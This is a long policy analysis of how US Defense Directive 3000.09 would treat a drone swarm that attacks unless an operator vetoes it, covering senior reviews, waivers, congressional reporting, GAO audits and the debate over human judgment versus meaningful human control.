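The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the officials with the review. Its members come from the Joint Staff and from the offices of the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing, and the officials who decide. If the Army asks, the group can also advise on whether a swarm needs the review and what problems it might face.

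The group has no vote, so a favorable opinion from it would not be an approval. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it gathers the information senior leaders need, "to essentially put the paper package together". The directive also provides for advice to the military services and defense agencies but not to companies, one gap that Wood and Hamilton's embedded advisers could fill.

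After fielding, part of the responsibility shifts to the combatant commanders. They must use the swarm in a way that is consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If officials approved it for 40-minute searches of open farmland, a commander may not send it into a town for two hours. The directive's re-review rule refers to modified weapons, so the commander might argue that the swarm had not been modified, but this use would still be outside its approval.

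In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text let the three reviewers request a waiver but joined their titles with "and", which could mean that they had to ask together. The 2023 text uses "or", so a single under secretary or the Vice Chairman can ask.

The bigger change is that the Deputy Secretary can now apparently waive the legal review as a condition of senior approval. The 2012 waiver could cover all the review criteria except the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception and covers the requirements "in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", and the legal review is one of the criteria in that section.

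Even with a waiver, the Army would probably still have to hold a legal review. Paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 directive requires the military departments to ensure that legal reviews take place when they acquire or modify these weapons. It lies outside the section that the Deputy Secretary can waive, and it refers to other Pentagon directives that also require legal reviews. The three officials, however, would probably not have to verify the Army's review. The Army might also not have to hold a preliminary review before formal development, because that requirement appears only among the criteria that the waiver covers.

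A waiver would likewise spare the Army from proving to the officials that operators can use the veto, but the general rules on human judgment, testing and operator training would remain. The Army would then judge its own compliance, probably under pressure to get the weapon into combat.

The Secretary would have 30 days after issuing the waiver to notify the defense committees, under the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the 2026 defense act. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last, though the directive itself puts no limit on a waiver's length. The Secretary can put some of the details in a classified annex and does not need the committees' agreement.

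### What the officials would be approving

If the swarm passed both rounds, three senior officials would have accepted that trained operators and commanders could exercise appropriate judgment with it in the missions and environments the Army described. Lawyers would have reviewed it, and testers would have tried it against realistic countermeasures. By contrast, the directive doesn't require these senior officials to review a semi-autonomous swarm.

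The officials could approve a swarm without trusting its veto. The criteria require a way to deactivate a swarm that misbehaves, but not a chance to cancel each attack, so they could even approve a swarm that attacks without announcing its targets first. They might approve the anti-tank swarm mainly because it searches a small, empty area for only half an hour, and regard the veto window as a useful extra. Another program could not then cite that approval as proof that a 20-second veto is enough in a crowded valley.

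Approval also couldn't establish whether an operator who stayed silent during a particular attack had agreed to the strike. Tests might show that operators cancel 99 percent of mistakes when the drones announce one target a minute, but not whether an operator in combat checked a given picture. The people who order and supervise the attack must still follow the law of war, even if officials approved the system months earlier.

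The officials could make their approval more informative by including a minimum veto window, a limit on announcements per operator, and a rule on what the drones do when the link fails. The directive doesn't require them to include these terms or publish their reasons. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

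## What is known of US drone programs and their reviews

As of December 2026, no offensive swarm fielded by US forces is publicly known to use a veto window. But little public information exists on how US drones select targets, and some of it comes from the companies that sell the drones. The table summarizes what is known about four projects.

| Project | What it is | What the operator does | If the operator doesn't respond | Public evidence |
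|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altius 600 and 700 | Drones that can find targets and coordinate attacks | Reportedly makes the final call on each attack | Reportedly no attack | An interview with the maker's chief executive, which conflicts with the company's marketing |
| Replicator | A 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap drones | Unclear, and probably differs between drones | Unclear | Official statements about the plan's goals |
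| Swarm Forge | A 2026 competition to test new ways of fighting with AI | Unclear | Unclear | A one-sentence official description |
| Project Whiplash | Armed autonomous jet skis in development | Unclear | Unclear | A brief mention in the press |

### Altius

Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones that work under a single operator. Its Lattice software links the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognize and track targets by themselves. According to Just Security, these drones can also coordinate "hunter-killer swarm behaviors", in which some drones typically look for targets and others attack them.

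In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a final call in which the operator must consent to an attack, although the company's slogan, "operator on the loop", suggests a veto. If that description is accurate, an attack does not go ahead when the operator gives no response.

The interview is better evidence than the slogan because it describes a particular step in an attack. It is still a manufacturer's account, and Just Security warns that companies tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. It is also three years old, and a software update can change what a drone does.

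It is also unclear what ensures that the operator makes the final decision. Just Security attributes this to both the drone's design and standard operating procedure. If the software blocks attacks without approval, a commander can't remove that safeguard by giving an order. If only the procedure requires approval, the drone may have a setting that lets it attack without an operator, and the Altius might then need the senior review under the directive's rule on modes.

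The department may well have the answer on file, because the 2023 directive requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt, but the department doesn't have to publish those documents. An outsider would learn most from asking what an Altius drone does when it has found a target and the operator doesn't respond.

### Replicator, Swarm Forge and Project Whiplash

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who signed the 2023 directive, announced Replicator that August. It was a plan to field thousands of drones within two years, cheap enough that commanders could risk losing them. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the plan aimed to keep pace with China, and that its funding was uncertain and its details vague.

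Replicator was a plan to buy many kinds of drones, so it does not fall into a single category under the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes Hicks as calling Replicator's systems "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. This means some of them could be autonomous weapons, but not all are.

Hicks also pointed out that the military has used autonomous weapons for decades, and gave Aegis and the Phalanx gun as examples. These show that the Pentagon is used to having operators supervise autonomous weapons, but both are defensive, so they are not a precedent for a swarm that hunts tanks.

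In November 2023, Bajak found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Outside experts expected faster computers and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if militaries used swarms. Exercising a veto within a limited window would be one such role. These predictions don't establish what the Pentagon later bought. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's robotics center, said at the time that the department had "no AI running around on its own". Her remark is weak evidence about the drones of 2026 because it dates from 2023.

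The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January made Swarm Forge one of seven "pace-setting projects" and describes it as a competition in which elite military units and technology companies discover, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI. Despite the name, the description doesn't mention drones, and the strategy doesn't explain what an operator would do or whether anyone could veto an attack. Each project had to hold its first demonstration with users within six months, by July 9, 2026.

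Tests like these don't need the senior review, but using an offensive swarm with a human veto in real operations would. A competition meant to scale up whatever works could quickly lead to such use.

The strategy also directs officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It orders a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute, such as the senior review.

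It is unclear whether the board could waive the senior review. The strategy doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, which allows a waiver only for urgent military need and leaves the decision to the Deputy Secretary. That rule is more specific than the board's general authority, so the natural reading is that it is an exception to that authority. But the strategy is newer and comes from the Secretary, who outranks the Deputy Secretary, so a developer in a hurry could reasonably argue for going to the board instead.

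Project Whiplash is an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis. Just Security writes that it could "eventually" become a fully autonomous weapon, which suggests that it isn't one yet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a recent memo sets near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

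### What the lack of a public example proves

According to a Just Security article, there are no known reports that US forces have deployed an offensive "fully autonomous" weapon, and no known Pentagon statement denying it. This may not apply to swarms with a human veto, because the article treats operator-supervised weapons as a separate level of autonomy. The article also argues that, on a natural reading, the directive means the military doesn't currently authorize the deployment of fully autonomous offensive weapons. That seems too strong, since three officials can approve a deployment without announcing it.

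The evidence is better for the years before 2023. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, and CSIS found in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to take one through it. An offensive veto swarm would have needed that review under the 2012 directive. The department had therefore not fielded such a swarm by 2022, unless it broke its own rules or misclassified a weapon.

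The department stopped giving such answers after it revised the directive. Over several months in 2023, DefenseScoop asked whether officials had reviewed or approved any autonomous weapons. In September a spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Horowitz had given a similar answer that summer, adding that there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems. In November a spokeswoman wouldn't tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment.

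In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but was unsure how much more to disclose because the matter was "not unclassified". The expert may have meant that a weapon was under review. But the expert went on to describe the rigor of the new directive, so the remark could also mean only that the new working group had begun its work.

The department's change from "none" to "no comment" in 2023 is weak evidence that the first review had begun. If the department answered "none" until a review began and then refused to answer, the refusal would reveal the review. To keep a future review secret, it would have to start refusing before there was one.

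The spokesperson gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for the secrecy. A plausible military reason to hide how a particular swarm works is that an enemy who knew the drones break off when they lose their radio link would know that jamming could stop the attack. That wouldn't justify hiding how many weapons have gone through the review, which the department disclosed in 2019, when the number was zero.

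Outsiders might learn of a veto swarm from its use in combat, as they did with some foreign drones. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Evidence from combat can still be disputed. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, but its maker, STM, rejects that description.

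A veto would be even harder to recognize from the outside. A swarm that needs an operator's approval to attack could use identical drones to one that attacks unless the operator vetoes it, and a video of a burning tank wouldn't show whether the operator had approved the strike or done nothing. Investigators would probably need the software's settings, the training manual or an account from an operator.

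The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that the Army hasn't issued veto swarms to hundreds of units, because thousands of soldiers would have to learn to use them and someone would probably talk. It is weak evidence that no secret unit has a small number of these drones. The January 2026 strategy orders the department to speed up the "special initiatives" in its classified annex.

### What Congress can find out

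Congress has since required the department to answer some of the questions it refused to answer in 2023. The 2025 defense act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*) requires a yearly report to the defense committees on lethal autonomous weapons. Each report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved or refused under the directive, those they are still reviewing, and those that have received a waiver. The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and the requirement ends four years later.

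The first report had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considered relevant, so the committees should be able to learn whether any weapon entered the review in 2023. The public may not find out, because the act doesn't require the department to publish the reports and lets it put material in a classified annex.

Three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. It described the reporting requirement but did not say whether the department had filed the report. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a July commentary on AI provisions in defense acts, doesn't say either. The second report is due on December 31, 2026.

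Even a complete report under Section 1066 might leave out some swarms that attack unless a human vetoes it, because the section doesn't define "lethal autonomous weapon system". Under the directive's definitions, such a swarm is autonomous when used offensively and should be included. But the Congressional Research Service distinguishes lethal autonomous weapons from supervised ones. If the Department of Defense did the same, it could argue that the veto makes the swarm a supervised weapon, which it needn't report. That argument would be hard to defend if the same swarm had just gone through the senior review as an autonomous weapon.

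The larger gap is that the lists omit exempt weapons. They cover only weapons that have gone through the review, are going through it, or have a waiver from it. If the Army decided that a swarm with a human veto escorting supply robots was exempt because it defends uncrewed vehicles, the swarm could be in service for years without appearing in a report.

The 2026 defense act separately requires a notice for each waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that waivers from earlier years might not appear in later annual reports, since each report covers only the time since the last one. For example, if the Deputy Secretary waived the review for a swarm in February 2027 and expected the waiver to last one year, the committees would get a notice by March and should see the waiver in that December's report. If the waiver stayed in force until 2029, they might hear nothing more about it. Basumallik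 and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

### The 2026 GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It audits guidance and oversight, so it doesn't provide the information about particular weapons that the department hasn't disclosed.

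Responsible AI is relevant to veto swarms because it is how the department puts its AI principles into practice, and the senior review requires a weapon to follow those principles. The office that runs Responsible AI belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who is represented in the working group that advises on the review.

The department adopted its AI principles in 2020. A 2021 memo added six broad tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO found that 29 of the 64 were unfinished in April 2026, but this count doesn't show how important the unfinished work is.

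The department authorized ten positions for its Responsible AI division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), by Chiara Eisner. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the ten positions included an AI ethicist, and that officials in the Chief Digital and AI Officer's office told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant positions or increase staffing. It also reports that GAO found the council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that time.

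The Chief Digital and AI Officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, and has since worked under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The same under secretary is responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. One person therefore has to speed up AI projects and help decide whether some of them should go ahead. This makes the independence of the other two officials more important, though it doesn't prove that the reviews are lax.

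In the summer of 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, the kind of software a swarm would use to label a vehicle as a tank. According to a photo caption in Eisner's story, three of the projects included weapons for target recognition and "counter-camouflage".

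Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and four had not. Four of the ten reported that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.

The last answer would be alarming from a program that needed the senior review, because officials must verify a monitoring system before fielding. But these results don't show whether any of the ten projects needed that review, or whether the weapons among them use consent or a veto. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. GAO cautions that the ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more.

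Some of the written answers describe problems that a veto swarm could also have. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. If testers can't examine a swarm's recognition software, they would find it harder to predict which mistakes an operator will have 20 seconds to catch. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the work on a secret swarm would presumably be done.

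GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, according to NPR. Neither recommendation would require the department to disclose anything about the senior review.

A separate GAO report on the Pentagon's operational testing office may matter more for veto swarms. After a May 2025 memo from the Secretary, the office cut many civilian positions, including those of staff who assess individual weapon programs. GAO warns that if the staff shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively. The three officials who decide whether to field a veto swarm would depend on those tests to learn whether operators can stop its mistakes in time.

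## Whether a veto gives an appropriate level of human judgment

Every swarm, with or without a senior review, must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary of the 2023 directive doesn't define that phrase, though it does define "operator" and "failure". Most of the official explanation comes from US statements at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) there since 2014.

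### What the standard requires

The standard requires a weapon to be designed so that people can exercise judgment over "the use of force". A swarm doesn't violate it just because one operator falls asleep. "The use of force" could mean a whole mission rather than each engagement. The standard also covers judgment by commanders, who may be many kilometers from the veto controls.

Other parts of the Department of Defense text are about what people do. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The screen must be clear enough for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". Under one of the department's AI principles, personnel "will exercise" appropriate judgment and care, which requires more than the ability to do so. A swarm could therefore have an acceptable design while the people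 using it failed to meet these requirements.

Explaining the United States' choice of words at the Geneva talks in 2016, Meier (2016) argued in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* that the relationship between people and machines extends through a weapon's whole development and use, and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". On this view, looking only at the 20 seconds before a drone dives leaves out most of the points at which people make decisions.

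The fullest account is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same talks. It separates judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who controlled every part of a weapon but pressed a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes it recommended would be exercising "little, if any, judgment".

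According to the paper, automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation. Taking control away from a person can also be useful. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. The pilot loses control for a moment, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

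The Congressional Research Service also reads the standard as requiring people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The 2018 paper states that the directive's wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons whose programming makes "decisions" about targeting.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* explains that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. One of those rules, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander who sends a drone must make that comparison, whether or not the drone can, and therefore can't excuse a bad strike by blaming the software.

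### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand, so less human involvement may be better for those systems. The United States also argues that technology changes so quickly that fixed international standards could be obsolete soon after governments agreed on them.

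US diplomats kept to this position in March 2026, when they rejected the term "human control" in a draft UN text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The article illustrates the flexibility by comparing a defense against drones with an armed drone circling over a city. The defense may need less human input in the moment.

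The directive doesn't require that a human have a chance to stop every engagement. If it did, all autonomous weapons would be operator-supervised, and there would be no need to define operator-supervised weapons separately. The same article therefore overstates the standard when it says that commanders and operators must keep the ability to override a weapon when necessary.

The standard's flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to apply. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks, complained in 2016 that it was unclear how much human judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed, and it is still unclear. A rule giving operators at least 30 seconds to veto an attack would be crude, but anyone could check whether a swarm met it. Under the actual standard, 20 seconds might be plenty in a desert and far too little in a town. The flexibility also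 lets officials demand more of a swarm than of a ship's gun, though the directive does not require them to.

### The case that a veto swarm complies

In the valley example, the commander makes several decisions before the operator sees any pictures. Suppose reconnaissance has found an enemy tank battalion moving through the valley, and the villagers left two days ago. The commander sends 12 drones, which can make at most 12 strikes, and limits them to attacking tanks along ten kilometers of the valley for forty minutes. A lawyer has looked at the plan. The commander's decisions cover how, when, where and why to use force, and each drone strike carries them out.

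Horowitz argued in May 2025 that appropriate human judgment means an informed human decision before the use of force, with someone accountable for it. With the Phalanx gun, for example, a commander authorizes its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats to track.

Horowitz goes further with the example of a future air-to-air missile that nobody can overrule after launch because communications are down. A commander authorizes force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then finds and attacks a target. Horowitz still counts the authorization and the launch as human judgment.

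If that missile meets the standard, a veto swarm with an equally careful commander should meet it too, since an operator can also cancel its attacks. The veto is an extra safeguard, and the swarm might comply without it. The veto would still be useful because it lets people respond to events after launch, when Horowitz's missile can no longer be recalled. The 2018 US paper gives the example of a ceasefire that takes effect between the authorization of an attack and the attack. The strike would then be an unintended engagement even if it hit the right target. An operator with a veto could stop the swarm before that happened.

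With some older weapons, too, nobody picks the individual target. The US paper cites the HARM missile, which homes in on radar signals, and SMArt 155, an artillery shell that senses a category of target and guides itself to it. In the paper's view, the people who fire these weapons have not handed the decision to a machine, and the weapons' sensors and programming help carry out what those people intended.

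No attacker can know exactly what will be happening when a weapon arrives. Singapore made this point at the Geneva talks in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The weather may change and the enemy may move, so a state can determine only the intended or expected circumstances of an attack, just as an artillery officer has to rely on expectations.

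These comparisons help, but the anti-tank swarm is a harder case than most of them. An artillery shell arrives within a minute or two, while the last drone in the valley may strike forty minutes after the commander's decision, and some villagers could have come back by then.

Target recognition is another difference. The US paper defends weapons that look for signatures specific to military objectives, such as radio frequencies that civilian objects generally don't emit. A tank's heat, size and shape are less reliable signs, because a combine harvester might look much the same on an infrared camera. This defense would therefore apply better to a swarm that hunts air-defense radars than to one that hunts tanks by their appearance.

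As a rule of thumb, Horowitz finds autonomous weapons easier to envision on a "cleaner" battlefield. He considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest to build and test, because situations and targets on the ground vary so much, and expects it to need a lot of human oversight. A flying drone avoids some of those difficulties, but it still has to pick out tanks in the same cluttered landscape. His argument shows that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, but not that every commander's authorization involves enough judgment for every kind of target.

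### The case that it does not

A veto swarm attacks both when the operator agrees with the software and when the operator never saw the attack announced, so a strike is not evidence that anyone judged it to be right.

The US position that reflexively approving a strike involves little or no judgment strengthens this objection. An operator who lets a strike proceed without thinking can hardly be exercising more judgment than one who approves it without thinking. A consent scheme at least requires the operator to notice that there is a decision to make.

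Defenders of the veto can reply that the standard only requires a design that allows judgment, but a design that regularly gives operators no time to look at the pictures doesn't allow much. Recording whether the operator opened each picture, and for how long, would make the lack of a veto more informative. A later US working paper, CCW GGE (2019), argues that new weapon technology could make it easier to investigate incidents, and such records would be an example. But a record that a picture was on the screen for eight seconds doesn't show what the operator concluded, or even that the operator looked at it.

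The other main objection is that the commander approved attacks only on tanks in general. Suppose the swarm finds two tanks that the commander didn't know about before launch, one in an empty orchard and the other beside a clinic. The software gives both the same label and a similar score because its designers trained it only to recognize tanks. If the operator doesn't look at the picture of the second tank, no one will have considered the danger to the clinic's patients before the swarm attacks.

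Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that to comply with the proportionality rule, the person using an autonomous weapon must determine at the time of a specific attack whether the civilian harm would be excessive, in an environment that may be complex and changing fast. A judgment made half an hour earlier about tanks in general would not meet that test.

Whether a veto gives an appropriate level of human judgment depends largely on what counts as one attack. If the launch of the whole swarm is one attack, the commander can weigh all the expected harm against the value of stopping the battalion. If each dive is an attack, somebody has to weigh the harm from each dive.

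Suppose the commander expects the swarm to destroy ten tanks and kill one civilian, and considers that proportionate. The civilian then dies beside the tenth tank, which had broken down and was of almost no use to the enemy. The overall result is what the commander accepted, but a person judging the strike on that tank alone would probably have canceled it. The directive doesn't specify whether to judge proportionality for the whole attack or for each strike.

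The best reply to the objection is that the plan could often keep the swarm away from clinics. But that protection is only as good as the commander's information, and a map won't show a family sheltering in a barn.

Human Rights Watch also distrusts the idea of safe areas. It accepts that populated places raise the risk, but warns that once a weapon exists, it is likely to spread or be misused. It compares the argument for safe areas to claims that cluster munitions would be safe to use against tanks in remote places. This is a reason to worry about building veto swarms at all, but it doesn't show that a commander who uses one in an empty desert has exercised too little judgment.

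Some objections may weaken as the software improves. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology can't do today. If a swarm never mistook a harvester for a tank, there would be one less reason for an operator to check each picture. But even if designers trained the software to recognize both a tank and a clinic near it, someone would still have to decide how much risk to the patients was acceptable.

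A veto may also encourage people to rely on one another's judgment. The commander may approve a larger area because the operator can cancel mistaken attacks, while the operator may hesitate to cancel because the commander approved the mission and the software reports high confidence. Each has a reason to think that someone else has dealt with the difficult question, so reviewers of the design would have to check whether anyone had.

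### Forty announcements in 20 seconds

Suppose 40 drones each notify the operator of a different target at the same moment. Assume the operator has the full 20 seconds to cancel, ignoring the radio delays discussed earlier, and needs eight seconds to inspect each picture.

The operator finishes two inspections in 16 seconds. The remaining four seconds are too short for a third, so 38 of the 40 attacks, or 95 percent, go ahead without a completed inspection.

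If four of the 40 targets are really harvesters and the operator opens two of the pictures at random, the chance that neither shows a harvester is 36/40 × 35/39, or about 81 percent. Even an operator who recognizes every harvester in the opened pictures and cancels only those attacks would save an average of 0.2 harvesters, and the drones would attack the other 3.8.

One operator would need 320 seconds to inspect all 40 pictures. The Army could assign 20 operators, which would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm, or have the drones announce one target every eight seconds. Spacing out the announcements seems most practical, though the drones would not announce the last target for more than five minutes, and it might drive away by then.

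At this pace, the operator can't judge each target separately. But the commander exercised judgment in setting limits on area, time and target type, which apply to all 40 attacks. If the enemy column is alone in a desert, the 38 uninspected pictures may all show tanks that the commander wanted to destroy.

If the first picture shows a harvester, the operator could still stop the whole swarm after eight seconds, with 12 seconds left. The software could also show the pictures with the lowest confidence scores first. That would help with blurred images, but not with a good decoy or an unfamiliar harvester that the software labels a tank with a high confidence score.

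Forty simultaneous announcements are close to the worst case for a swarm of this size. Drones searching a large area will usually find targets at different times, so the operator can inspect a larger share of them. But the drones might well find a whole column at once, which is also when a commander would most want the swarm to attack quickly.

### How operators have behaved

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, compared consent with a veto in a simulation. Twelve people used one, two or four unmanned aircraft to search for targets. They flew manually, approved the software's proposals (consent), or let it act unless they objected (veto). The software was always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for others. Participants did not know which version they had. Consent had some clear performance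 advantages over both the veto and manual control. That supports the critics, but the sample was small and nobody controlled more than four aircraft, far fewer than a swarm of 40.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that approval by a person isn't enough either, though two accidents can't show whether requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto. In March, the software mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Army of None*, the crew had made its launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the missiles launched without a separate order to fire. After studying these accidents, the United States concluded that better training and adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes.

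Newer evidence comes from Gaza, where Israel used a system called Lavender to help identify people as targets. The Lieber Institute article says operators often spent only 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10 percent. The Cove, an Australian Army journal, notes that these figures are disputed. They come from reporting based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Israel's military called them baseless. If the figures are roughly right, they show that consent can become a formality when there are too many targets, but not that a veto would have worked better.

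### The rival standard of meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want a test based on human control rather than judgment. Human Rights Watch (2018) prefers "meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets, and explains that words like "meaningful" or "effective" emphasize that control shouldn't be illusory. Human Rights Watch (2020) adds that "control" is a stronger and broader term than "judgment". By its count, at least three-quarters of the states in that year's discussions focused on human control.

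A cancel button gives only illusory control if the operator has no time to use it. Even with enough time, the operator of a veto swarm has little meaningful control, because the software selects the targets and the operator can only stop the attack or let it proceed. An operator who had time to inspect every picture would have a stronger claim to meaningful control, but Sharkey, who ranks a veto one step below consent, rejects both.

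The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position but is more permissive about weapons aimed at equipment. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016) called decisions to kill and destroy a human responsibility, and its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments in November to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It wanted other autonomous weapons to be limited in targets, area, duration and scale, used only where there are no civilians, and supervised so that people can intervene in time. A small swarm with a human veto might meet those conditions when hunting tanks in an empty desert but would not near a town.

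Replying for the United States, Meier objected that "meaningful human control" is subjective and hard to understand. The 2018 US paper adds that control systems vary too much between weapons for a common standard to be useful, and that control is a way of complying with the law, "not an end in itself". Horowitz objects that the phrase, like the loop terms, implies more supervision than many existing weapons have.

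The complaint about subjectivity is weak, because "appropriate" is at least as subjective as "meaningful". Horowitz's reply is more convincing against anyone who thinks a person must watch each weapon all the way to its target, but not all supporters of human control mean that. *Filling the Empty Box*, an ESIL essay on international law, frames the question as which types and levels of control different weapons need.

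*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists three widely accepted forms of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment in which it operates, and through interaction between people and the machine during use. The commander in the valley exercises the first two by choosing tanks as the target and setting limits on the area and time, and the veto is an example of the third. If human control is defined this broadly, much of the case for the veto swarm would also support the claim that it is under human control.

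US allies use both kinds of language. According to The Cove, one British policy document calls for "appropriate human oversight" and another for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The journal describes the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related, differing mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. A UN draft from December 2025, CCW GGE (2025), combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

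The disagreement is therefore over whether a commander's limits can ever replace a person's decision about each target or group of targets. An exchange in the United Nations transcript is relevant, although the speakers were discussing which weapons to call autonomous, not how much judgment to require. Israel argued that once people have determined the specific target, they have already made the critical judgment, regardless of exactly when the attack happens. Norway accepted that a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road is a specific group, but not that all enemy vehicles are.

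Both positions fit a swarm whose operator selects one tank column before launch. Israel's argument offers much less support for using a swarm to attack any tank it finds, because nobody has determined the specific targets.

No treaty has settled the matter. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that in September 2026 American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the UN text in the last 15 hours of negotiations, deleting the human review safeguards and a requirement that AI weapons operate predictably and reliably. A rule that people must review every target before a strike would have been very hard to reconcile with a swarm that attacks even when nobody has reviewed the target.

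When the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record at a United Nations meeting that the remaining references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. At a conference in November, the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the instrument's legal status remains open and that either Russia or the United States can veto binding rules. So US commanders have not accepted meaningful human control as an obligation, although others demand it of the United States.

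### When each argument would succeed

The argument that a veto complies with the directive holds if the commander's judgment is still accurate when a drone strikes. That requires recent reconnaissance showing no civilians in the area, a search short enough that this is unlikely to change, and a limit on the number of attacks. Tests must also have shown that the software rarely confuses tanks with other vehicles in that landscape. For a 15-minute search of empty desert, these conditions could be enough even if the operator never looked at a picture.

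The case against relying on a veto succeeds when the plan depends on the operator to notice what the commander couldn't know. If the Army relies on the operator to cancel attacks on harvesters or barns, the operator must have time to find them. An operator who needs eight seconds per picture can check only two of 40 simultaneous announcements in a 20-second window. The operator also needs pictures that show the surroundings and enough training to disagree with the software.

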